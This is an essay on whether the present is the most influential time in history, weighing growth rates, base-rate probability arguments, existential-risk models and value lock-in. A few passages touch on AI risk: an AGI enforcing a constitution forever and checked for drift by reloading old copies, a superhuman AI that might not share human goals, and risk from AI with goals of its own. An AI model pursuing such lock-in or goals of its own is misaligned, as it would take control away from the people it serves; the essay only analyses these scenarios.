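Karnofsky considers three ways present growth could end (stagnation, explosion and collapse) but omits a gentler one, the "simmer scenario", in which growth slows to perhaps 0.2% a year and then continues for tens of thousands of years. This is still about three times the farming-era rate, and it would double the economy every 350 years. After 25,000 years, roughly the time light takes to reach the nearest neighbouring galaxy, the economy would be about 5×10²¹ times its present size. That is far less than one present-day world economy per atom, so the arithmetic that rules out 2% growth does not rule out this scenario.

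Suppose an invention as important as the computer arrives every 50 years at 2% growth and every 500 years at 0.2%. A civilization growing at 0.2% would then make another fifty such inventions in 25,000 years. Its institutions would have to adapt to each one, so it is hard to imagine one set of values lasting throughout, and no century would be especially important.

This is a serious possibility, and it would make the present less special, though still unusual. If growth stays at 2% for one more century before it slows, two of the 52 inventions, or about 4%, will come in that century, while later centuries will average one-fifth of an invention each. The present century would still be ten times as likely as the average later century to contain the decisive invention, but the odds would be about 25 to 1 that it came later.

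Slow growth doesn't rule out lock-in either. Suppose each major invention has a 5% chance of letting somebody permanently lock in civilization's values. There is then about an even chance that this happens by the fourteenth invention, some 6,000 years from now. Later inventions matter less because those values may already be locked in by then.

### Now or the next thousand years

MacAskill's caveat that unusual growth does not single out the present from the next few millennia matters to donors. A donor who learns that the most influential time probably lies somewhere in the next 5,000 years has a reason to save, unless she also learns that it is near the beginning of that period.

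Karnofsky has heard a blunter version of this from readers, who told him to call them in a few thousand years. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to imagine how things would look to an observer billions of years old, for whom today's level of growth has only just begun. He thinks this makes people more open to strange possibilities and better at noticing the ones they could affect. That is a good reason to take the observer's view sometimes. But someone deciding when to spend her money needs to distinguish 2026 from 4026, and the two years look almost the same to that observer.

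Karnofsky largely accepts this in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, where he imagines a "conservative" who agrees that humanity will eventually settle the galaxy but thinks it will take 500 years, or even 100,000. The difference between this view and his own would not fill a single pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. Yet he concedes that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular". He still holds that people today belong to a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live, at an extraordinarily significant time, and that even their slight effects on the world 100,000 years from now might be amplified across a galaxy. This hope depends on those effects lasting and on people being able to foresee them, and an unusual growth rate guarantees neither.

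The comparison with the whole future may be the wrong one, because only people who could receive a donor's resources matter to her decision. MacAskill credits this point to Greg Lewis, a commenter on the 2019 post, and responds by considering the narrower claim that people today are among the very most influential of those who will live over the next 1,000 years. He finds this much more plausible than the original claim but still unlikely, since it would be a coincidence if the people alive now could do more good than anyone else in that period. He also cautions against assuming that resources can't reach people more than 1,000 years away. A fund that grew for that long might own much of the world, so even a small chance of success could be worth a lot.

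The coincidence is not very great, however. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a response to the chapter, supposes that there is one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years in which altruists should spend rather than save. Before we consider any evidence, the chance that we are in that period is 20/1,000, or 1 in 50. That is a reason for scepticism, but ordinary evidence can overcome it. Evidence need only multiply the odds by about five and a half to raise the chance to 1 in 10.

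An unusual growth rate may not narrow down the most influential time at all. If the economy keeps growing at 2% a year for the next thousand years, every century will have the same growth rate, so the rate gives no reason to pick one century over another. It helps only if fast growth will end soon. Suppose fast growth lasts for two more centuries, and there is a 50% chance that one of those two is the most influential of the ten. Each then has a 25% chance, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely.

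MacAskill reports that growth in the most advanced economies already seems to be slowing, and that falling birth rates may bring slow or even negative growth by the end of the coming century. He uses this to argue that people may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. But if he is right about growth, the present differs from most of the coming millennium more than his caveat allows. Whether that makes the present more influential again depends on whether growth is related to influence.

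### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's broader case against the importance of the present starts from the self-sampling assumption, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this assumption, you should first reason as if you were a random member of the population you belong to. If all you knew about yourself was that you lived in Scotland, for instance, the chance that you were one of its 100 funniest people would be 100 in 5.4 million.

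MacAskill applies this to everyone who will ever live. With a billion people per century for a billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion people to come. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with that many people at each star, there would be a trillion trillion people. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, which he compares to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be one in a hundred million.

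Improbable things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe your eyes when you see one. MacAskill replies that some improbable claims are also "fishy". If somebody deals you the whole pack in perfect order, you have good reason to suspect that nobody shuffled it, because that would explain the order much better than chance. Likewise, you have good reason to suspect an argument that you are among the most influential people ever, because bad reasoning about the importance of one's own time is common and explains the conclusion far better than a one in a hundred million coincidence.

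One of his examples is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin state in ancient China, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si had some reason to think so, since Qin did unite China, and although the dynasty fell within about fifteen years, the ideal of a united empire outlived it by two millennia. But people in many other times and places could have said much the same just as sincerely. The 2019 post mentions the rise of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars.

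A Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill says that raising the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of ten million. A randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of about three. The arguments that this is a decisive time are informal, mostly concern events that haven't happened yet, and have faced little criticism from outsiders, so he doubts that they deserve much more weight than such a trial.

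The 2019 post reaches a similar result another way. If only one century in the last hundred seemed to its inhabitants like the most important ever, apparent evidence of importance turns up at least 1% of the time when the claim is false. Such evidence can therefore multiply the odds by at most 100. At the time, MacAskill put his final probability for the present century between 0.1% and 1%, and added that the figures felt "very made-up and very unstable". His later chapter gives no such estimate.

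### What if the future is short?

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's claim differs from the one Parfit and others make when they call this the hinge of history. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that there will be an astronomical number of future people. If we knew that his claim was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. But Parfit and the others make their claim largely because they think humanity might not survive.

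Mogensen therefore replaces the assumption of a huge future with a huge *expected* future, which is compatible with a serious risk of extinction soon. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If you knew N, your chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since you don't, you have to average 1/N over the possible values of N, which gives E(1/N). This can be very different from 1/E(N), which you get by averaging the population first.

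Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people will follow. The average population is enormous, so 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion. But in the first case N is 7,700, so that case alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to E(1/N). This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

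Mogensen also considers whether the argument would work if it counted people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. He answers that a donor cannot give money to the dead, and that MacAskill himself believes people today have more influence than anyone in the past.

The correction is right, but nearly all of the extra probability comes from the case in which humanity dies out with the present generation. In that case, some people are among the million most influential because they have so few competitors, even if nobody could have prevented the disaster. A high rank among 7.7 billion people doesn't guarantee any particular amount of influence. If humanity instead survives and spreads through the galaxy, the chance of being near the top is still one in a million trillion on MacAskill's assumptions.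 MacAskill thinks Parfit would have endorsed a claim about this second case, that people alive now are among the most influential ever if civilization survives the next few centuries. So Mogensen's arithmetic shows that a low starting probability is no reason to dismiss a risk of extinction, but not that the same starting probability is wrong for people at the beginning of a long future.

### Should early people start with better odds?

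If humanity goes extinct or someone permanently locks in civilization's values, nobody later gets another chance to decide the matter. This is a reason to think earlier times are more likely than later ones to be the most influential.

MacAskill reports that Ord proposed doing this with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown rate. For a one-off event with an unknown chance per period, this prior implies that after n periods without the event, the chance of it in the next period is 1/(2n + 2). If our species has existed for 2,000 centuries and no such event has occurred, this century's chance is about 1 in 4,000. The unit again makes a large difference. If we count people instead of centuries, the 100 billion who have lived amount to 13 groups the size of the present generation, and the present generation's chance is 1 in 28.

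MacAskill thinks the proposal is a red herring. He agrees that early people may be more likely to be influential, but wants to treat the reasons as evidence rather than build them into the starting probability. He also objects on technical grounds that the answer depends heavily on which population you choose, as the two figures above suggest, and that without some modification the method gives inconsistent probabilities when applied to several hypotheses at once. He adds that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful", and that it would have predicted that the most influential people very probably lived in the past.

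Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that humanity would get through its first 2,000 centuries without the event is only about 1.3%. If the event hasn't happened yet, that is considerable evidence against the prior.

Restoring MacAskill's numbers still leaves out uncertainty about which prior to use. Suppose you began with equal confidence in the Jeffreys prior and in an even spread over ten million centuries. After 2,000 uneventful centuries, your confidence in the Jeffreys prior would fall to about 1.2%. But that prior gives this century such a high chance of being the most influential that your overall probability would be about 1 in 310,000, some thirty times higher than under the even spread alone. *Some initial thoughts* expresses sympathy for this kind of uncertainty about the starting point, and I am sympathetic to it too. A probability of one in a million trillion makes sense only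 if you are almost certain that you have chosen the right way to assign it.

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) argues that if the future is long, the main surprise is being alive so early. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Roughly a tenth of those early people are alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being early at all. Shlegeris argues that influence is not so strange given that we are early. Like Parfit, he notes that a civilization confined to one planet is easier to destroy, and he adds that dangerous technologies may arrive before the ones that protect against them.

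Shlegeris concludes that someone who trusts the random-sampling rule should mainly doubt that we are early, and think that either the future is short or we are living in a simulation of an early period. MacAskill can answer part of this because he also accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds in proportion to how many people they contain. A long future contains more people, which exactly offsets the improbability of finding yourself near its start. But we still know that if the future is long, we are early, and people who know their place in a sequence no longer have to reason as if they could be anywhere in it.

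Shlegeris adds that the same rule poses a problem for those who want to save. If money can grow for centuries, people early in a long history can do far more good by investing than almost anyone after them, which also makes them extraordinary. MacAskill's definition avoids a formal contradiction because it leaves out investment, but it would still be odd to reject one claim because it makes us too special and then rely on another that does the same.

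To raise the probability that the present century is the most influential from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, we need a total Bayes factor of about 1.1 million. If we grant MacAskill's 10% and a fast-growth period of 10,000 years, growth contributes a factor of 10,000, and other evidence has to contribute about 110. If the period lasts only 500 years, other evidence has to contribute about 5.5. But the 10% itself came from a causal argument about inventions, so anyone who accepts it on those grounds can't count the same argument again as part of the other evidence.

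## Ways rapid change could raise influence over the future

MacAskill's 10% figure depends on the claim that a few inventions will decide the future and that fast growth brings them sooner. Two other arguments link the present economy to influence. One is that rapid change may make institutions and values easier to alter shortly before they become fixed. The other is that any sum of money is a larger share of the world economy now than it would be in a much bigger civilization. Each argument needs a premise that growth figures alone cannot establish.

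### Reaching critical inventions sooner

MacAskill argues that a civilization moves through the "space of all technological inventions" more quickly when progress is fast, which raises its chance of finding a critical one in any given period. Suppose there are 1,000 major inventions to make, five of them are critical, and nobody knows which five. A century that produces 100 inventions has a 41% chance of producing at least one critical invention, compared with about 2.5% for a century that produces only five inventions.

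Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have built them from household materials. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on this hypothesis, Bostrom thinks that after such a discovery every state would have to keep its citizens under continuous surveillance. The essay also reports that he would count a fall of more than half in world output, lasting over a decade, as devastation, so the disaster need not be permanent. MacAskill thinks people would very likely rebuild after a collapse, so a black ball could ruin several generations without determining what happens in the distant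 future.

Faster technological progress brings every invention sooner but doesn't change which inventions are possible. That is enough for MacAskill's argument, which is about when the critical inventions arrive, but it doesn't show that a donor can do more good when they arrive quickly.

Suppose civilization will make ten dangerous inventions, over either 50 years or 1,000. In the faster history, someone with a 50-year career lives through all ten, whereas in the slower one she would see half of one on average. But people in the faster history have only five years on average to deal with each invention before the next one comes, instead of a hundred.

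Now suppose philanthropists spend one unit a year on safety in both histories, so each invention gets five units in the fast one and 100 in the slow one. The value of an extra unit depends on what it can buy:

- If each unit reduces the danger from an invention by the same amount, however much others have spent, an extra unit does equal good in both histories.
- If returns diminish so that an extra unit adds a/x, as in the logarithmic example earlier, it does twenty times as much good in the fast history, because others have spent so little on each invention.
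- If a defence takes twenty years of testing or negotiation regardless of the budget, an extra unit may do nothing in the fast history, because the next invention arrives before the defence is ready.

When many critical inventions arrive in a short time, influence per unit of resources could therefore be high, ordinary or very low. To tell which, a donor would need to know whether money or time is the scarcer input for the inventions she is worried about.

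A better reason to think that speed raises influence is that faster invention makes the order of inventions easier to change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Delaying a dangerous invention by five years will often let a protective one overtake it if new inventions arrive every five years, but only about one time in twenty if they arrive once a century. If the delay takes the same effort in both cases, that effort achieves much more when inventions come faster.

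Changing the order can also backfire. One example in the paper is bringing forward an AI that far surpasses humans. If it shared human goals, it could help people through other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. But researchers would have less time to make sure it shared those goals, which, according to the paper, could cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

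Whether faster technological progress is more dangerous depends on how the danger arises. Some dangers, usually called state risks, continue for as long as civilization has a certain technology. Nuclear stockpiles, for example, could cause a catastrophe in any year that they exist. Other dangers, called transition risks, come from the act of invention, as when a laboratory creates a new virus and lets it escape.

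*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that speeding up technology across the board usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the chance of one in the next few years.

Their January 2025 presentation starts with the hazard rate δ, the risk of catastrophe per unit of time. Adding up the hazard over all time gives the cumulative risk X, and the probability that civilization survives forever is e^(−X). If X is 0.1, this probability is 90%, and if X is 1, it is 37%. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually.

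Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Civilization spends less time at each level if it advances faster, so we can add up the risk by level instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, going through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the cumulative risk from that range. It may still look reckless at the time, because civilization reaches the most dangerous levels sooner and the yearly risk rises. They point out that concern for the short term can therefore justify slowing down even when concern for the long term doesn't. Stopping is the worst policy in the model, because if technology stays forever at a level that carries any risk, the risk accumulates without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

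A temporary burst of progress could raise or lower total risk if an equal slowdown follows it. This matters for the growth anomaly because today's growth must eventually slow. If it slows after people have developed cheap and terrible weapons but before they have developed defences, civilization could spend a very long time at a dangerous level of technology.

To include the risk from invention itself, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Dividing by speed, as before, gives a risk per invention proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed cancels out, and ten inventions carry the same total risk whether they take 50 years or 1,000. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each invention. This could happen if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, for instance because the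 same few people have to supervise them all.

The ten inventions can illustrate both kinds of risk together. Suppose existing dangers carry a hazard of 0.1% a year until the tenth invention removes them, and that each invention adds 0.005 to X when one arrives every five years.

| Time taken for the ten inventions | Chance of catastrophe if speed doesn't affect the risk of an invention (ζ = 1) | Chance of catastrophe if the risk is proportional to speed (ζ = 2) |
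|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 65% | 63% |
| 50 years | 10% | 10% |
| 10 years | 6% | 23% |

With these made-up numbers, taking a thousand years is by far the most dangerous course in both columns, because it means the longest exposure to existing dangers. But in the last column, going too fast also raises the risk, and 50 years is the safest possible pace. In a passage from the December 2025 version of the paper, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that when inventions become riskier with speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." They add in the abstract of that version that the safest rate "may easily be high".

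### Whether safety keeps up

The result changes if safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on technological growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2, and civilization has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as 1 + t to the power of 1.5, X is infinite and civilization is doomed. The policy factor is the same in both cases, but in the second, faster technological growth keeps the hazard from falling quickly enough for X to be finite.

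Trammell and Aschenbrenner think good policy would respond to growth. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls as safety spending catches up, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have long used to describe pollution. Expected growth also gives the planner more reason to protect the future now, because that future looks more prosperous. Even a planner who cares little about the distant future would behave this way.

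In an early solo version of the paper, Aschenbrenner concluded that people may now be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", because they have technology advanced enough to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He also allowed that if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has steeply diminishing returns, a catastrophe may be impossible to avoid in the end.

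Early underspending on safety seems to be the most promising link between growth and influence. While society spends little on safety, someone who cares about the distant future can fund valuable projects that nobody else will pay for. Her money will add less later, when richer governments fund those projects themselves. But the argument depends on safety spending being too low for the danger at first and then catching up, and critics have questioned whether greater wealth would make it catch up.

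The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but still rejects it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objects that Aschenbrenner's early model assumes that consumption drives existential risk, when the most worrying risks probably come from advancing technology. The later version partly addresses this objection by making the hazard depend on the level of technology. But it measures that level by how much consumption the technology makes possible, so it doesn't cover a world in which dangerous technology advances quickly while living standards stay the same.

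A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a post on the early version, raises a different objection. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that fear doesn't go away when they get rich. This is hard to answer within the model because it has a single planner and therefore no rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons during decades when both were getting much richer.

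In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the effect of growth on extinction risk depends heavily on the planner. In one scenario, AI runs the world, nobody reduces existential risk, and the hazard rises with consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely each year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50:50. So it is uncertain whether rapid progress raises or lowers total risk, and a donor who knew the total still wouldn't know how much she could reduce it. Moving quickly through a dangerous stage may lower the total risk but concentrate what remains in a few decades.

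### Loosening before setting

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass. While the glass is hot, people can blow it into many shapes. It may eventually cool and become much harder to change, or it may shatter before then.

Fast growth could keep a society's institutions and values easier to shape. New industries move people to cities, give them new rivals and allies, and raise questions that existing laws don't cover. But growth doesn't make everything easier to change. Britain's basic form of government, a monarch and Parliament, survived the Industrial Revolution, even though Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and had extended the vote to nearly all adults by 1928.

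Even where growth makes institutions easier to change, this gives people lasting influence only if the institutions later become harder to change. If a reformer can easily change a law, her opponents can usually change it back just as easily. Suppose everything becomes ten times as easy to change and stays that way. A unit of resources might then bring about ten times as many reforms, but each would last about a tenth as long. In the formula for influence, persistence would fall by the same factor as the change in probability rises.

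Timing matters greatly if institutions do harden. Suppose a reform has a 5% chance of being overturned each year, but institutions will harden 50 years from now and the annual chance will then fall to 0.01%. A reform made today has about an 8% chance of surviving until the hardening and an expected duration of about 790 years. A reform made ten years before the hardening has a 60% chance of surviving until then and an expected duration of about 6,000 years. If institutions never harden, a reform lasts about 20 years on average, no matter when it is made. People at the end of a malleable period can therefore have far more influence than people in the middle of it. MacAskill allows in his chapter that earlier people could still matter a lot if they shaped the values of those alive when lock-in happens, though in this example most of their reforms would be gone by then.

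MacAskill's favourite kind of historical evidence is the purge, in which rulers entrench one set of values by destroying the others. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) quotes a passage from his book on the Cathars, a heretical Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against them in 1209. According to MacAskill, the crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars over the next twenty years, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

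Historians disagree about whether an organised Cathar church existed. Robert Moore and Mark Pegg argue that churchmen largely constructed the idea of one out of scattered dissent and local custom, while others, including Peter Biller, defend the older view that it was real. If Moore and Pegg are right, the crusade enforced conformity but didn't eliminate a rival system that might otherwise have spread. On either account, the crusade is weak evidence for a connection with growth, since rulers could entrench values without economic upheaval, at a time when world output was doubling roughly once in a thousand years.

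MacAskill also suggests that the American Founders may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if the liberal values in their Constitution survive long enough for far more durable institutions to adopt them. Those values have lasted more than two centuries in modified form. But the Constitution also protected the slave trade until 1808, and later generations removed its protections for slavery. In 1787 it would have been hard to predict which parts would last.

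### Why the glass might set

Past change is evidence of future change only if its causes continue. Dynasties, empires and moral codes have kept changing throughout recorded history, so one could object that they may always do so. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

Growth is one cause of shifts in the balance of power, and it has to slow down. MacAskill argues that once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new technology will stop upsetting that balance. This is the most direct connection between the growth anomaly and lock-in. If the anomaly is a burst of discovery between two long periods of slow growth, the world after it should have fewer technological shocks.

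Slow growth has never been enough to make values permanent. The farming era lasted about 10,000 years with very little growth, and its rulers still fell to invasions, famines, plagues and quarrels over the succession. For values to become permanent, these other causes of change would have to stop too.

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would allow a single power that dominated the world to enforce a constitution forever. Forethought's essay summarises the method. The dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives that AGI control of an automated police force and army. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Whenever the working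 systems have learned enough that they might have drifted from their original purpose, it reloads an old copy to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Other technologies could remove the remaining causes of change. A ruler who didn't age would not have to plan for a succession. People who could choose the preferences of their children, or of the AI systems they create, could produce a generation with no wish to rebel. And if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could keep their shares of the world indefinitely, even if none of them ruled all of it.

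Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. This definition covers more than the persistence of one institution. A government might keep changing after lock-in, but within a narrower range. MacAskill thinks there is no sharp line between lock-in and other ways early events affect later ones.

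A regime could start with temporary power and extend it. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses them to become secure for another twenty, then uses those to secure another forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing in each period. It would then have a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than ten million years. If each period stayed at ten years, it would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Doubling the period makes this difference because it halves the yearly risk of failure. No historical government has kept this up for long, and MacAskill's case depends on technology making it possible.

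He also questions whether human extinction would be as final as people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Someone who expected those civilizations to be as good as a human one would value preventing extinction perhaps 75% less than someone who ignored them. Preventing extinction would still be enormously valuable, but its value depends on a judgement about what would replace humanity, even though extinction is the clearest case of a permanent outcome.

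MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, and much of it comes from his view that AGI is likely to arrive within decades.

### Karnofsky's doubts about lock-in

Karnofsky makes similar claims with less confidence. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and lists it among the weakest parts of his series. He thinks technology could largely remove several causes of change: ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and rulers' inability to monitor their subjects. He is less sure about competition between societies, because advanced technology wouldn't obviously stop them from attacking each other.

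He suggests several ways conquests might stop overturning old values. Whoever first automated science could gain a lead over everyone else equivalent to centuries of progress, powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could prove easy to defend. But each is a further assumption, and if none holds, new conquests could keep overturning old values.

Competition might still have predictable results. Karnofsky refers to a critique on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, which implies that competition would fill the world with beings who do almost nothing but work, because the population would grow until nobody could survive without working that much. If so, the long-run outcome would be fairly settled even though no ruler had locked in any values. A third possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevent both permanent rule and unlimited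 competition.

Karnofsky argues that if this century determines whether the future is locked in or open, it could be the most important of all, even if the future turns out to be open. This is true only if the openness lasts, because a society that could later fall under permanent rule has only postponed the decision. He acknowledges this danger, noting that a society without lock-in remains at risk of it, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

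He thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because the more modest of his two claims about this century doesn't depend on it. But losing lock-in would be serious for a longtermist, because if later events overwrite what people decide now, the persistence term in the formula for influence becomes small, and high malleability can't make up for that.

### A larger share of a small world

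MacAskill also argues that people today could be influential because civilization is still small. It occupies one planet, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else nearly instantly. A message to the nearest other solar system would take four years, and one across the galaxy would take 100,000. If people eventually settle the galaxy, any given amount of money will be a far smaller fraction of the total than it is today. MacAskill says this should cause a "major update" towards thinking that people now are among the most influential ever, but not enough to make it likely.

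Suppose the direction of civilization depends on a contest between people with different values, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. An extra dollar then raises its side's chance by roughly one over the total. If the economy and everyone's spending grow a thousandfold, the same dollar has a thousandth of the effect.

This argument requires only that people live early in the history of a civilization that later becomes much bigger. Neither past nor future growth has to be fast. If the world economy had reached its present size through hundreds of thousands of years of slow growth, a dollar would be the same share of it as now. At 2% a year, the economy will be a thousand times as large in about 350 years, while at the farming-era rate this would take about 10,000 years. With slower growth, people would keep their large shares for much longer, so many more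 generations would be in the same favourable position as the present one.

A small world population multiplies only the influence that people already have for other reasons. When farming began, the world had perhaps a few million people, and an average person's share of its resources was more than a thousand times as large as an average person's today. But hardly anyone thinks those farmers were more influential, because they didn't know enough to use their share to shape the distant future and had no way to make its effects last.

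A donor's share of the world's resources also matters less for some problems than for others. In a struggle over values, a donor's influence depends on how much they spend compared with their opponents. Deflecting an asteroid, however, takes a certain amount of equipment and skill, and costs the same whether the world economy is large or small. In a larger economy, one donor's contribution might be unnecessary because others could easily pay, but it would still buy as much deflection.

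MacAskill also doubts that living on one planet adds much to existential risk. He puts the yearly risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million. Astronomers have found all the nearby asteroids more than 10 km across, and many mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Almost two-thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential risk this century comes from AI with goals of its own, and living on a second planet would add little protection against that.

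Having a large share of the world early on matters later only if some mechanism preserves that share as civilization grows. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a possible mechanism in space settlement. If whoever first reaches a star system can hold it indefinitely, the groups that are powerful when settlement begins could keep their share of the galaxy permanently. Without some such mechanism, today's donors would have no particular influence over a much larger future civilization, despite their large share of today's smaller one.

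Even with rapid change, the period in which people can easily influence the whole of civilization may last long. MacAskill thinks people might stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so civilization would be almost as easy to influence if people settled the solar system. A fund that grew as fast as the economy would keep its share, so civilization's small size is not by itself a reason for a donor to spend the money this century.

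## Ways rapid change could make the future harder to steer

Rapid change could also reduce people's influence over the distant future. MacAskill points out that long-term projects are easier to plan and fund in a stable world. Most people care mainly about their own lifetimes and neglect projects whose benefits come much later, so patient altruists can fund some of these projects cheaply. He argues that patient altruists lose this advantage in a period of rapid change, because a plan for the next two centuries would have to anticipate inventions that nobody can predict.

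In the 1830s the Swedish navy began planting oaks on the island of Visingsö so that later generations would have timber for warships. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after navies had switched to steel.

Suppose a project pays off only after 200 years. If events have a 0.1% chance each year of making it useless, it has an 82% chance of still being useful when it matures. If the yearly risk is 2%, its chance of still being useful falls below 2%, so its expected value is about 46 times lower.

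MacAskill makes this objection in a single paragraph that combines several distinct problems. Rapid change could make the consequences of an action harder to predict or shorter-lived. It could also let competition, rather than anyone's choice, decide the outcome. These problems affect different kinds of action, and each affects some actions more than others.

### Control before knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in steering new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, companies, workers and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the 1900s and thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

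Fast growth makes the dilemma worse only if technologies spread faster than people learn about them. Suppose a new chemical causes a disease that takes twenty years to appear. If industry takes fifty years to become dependent on the chemical, regulators have thirty years after learning of the harm to restrict it cheaply. If industry becomes dependent within ten years, regulators learn of the harm too late to do so. Better instruments and statistics speed up some kinds of learning, but observing a drug's effects on people over forty years still takes forty years.

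Governments can sometimes control a technology even after it has spread. Chemists developed CFCs, a family of refrigerants, in the late 1920s. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. By then the industry was worldwide, but manufacturers could replace CFCs at a bearable cost. Collingridge himself advised favouring technologies that people can monitor and correct cheaply. This advice can help in a fast-changing world because following it doesn't require foreseeing every harm.

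### Not knowing which direction is better

Even someone who can change an outcome may not know which change would be good. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the first, helping an old woman across the road will slightly delay some drivers, which may change when they conceive children and so who is born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but not helping her is just as likely to produce one, so Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects.

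The harder version, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when the reasons on each side are real but not symmetrical, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, which could plausibly help or harm later generations through its effects on wages, farmland, politics and the number of inventors.

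Rapid change makes it harder to predict how an action will affect later generations. In a village where life hardly changes, a gift of land will probably help the grandchildren in the same way it helped the grandparents. In an industrial economy, the same gift might keep a family on a farm that machines are about to make unprofitable.

To see how much this matters, suppose an action helps with probability p and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected value is then:

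expected value = stakes × (2p − 1)

In a turbulent period with stakes of 4 and a 55% chance of helping, the action is worth 0.4. In a calmer period with stakes of 1 and a 75% chance of helping, it is worth 0.5. The calmer period therefore offers more influence, even though its stakes are much lower.

| Chance that the action helps | Expected value per unit of stakes | Stakes needed to match stakes of 1 at 75% |
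|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 5 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No stakes are high enough |

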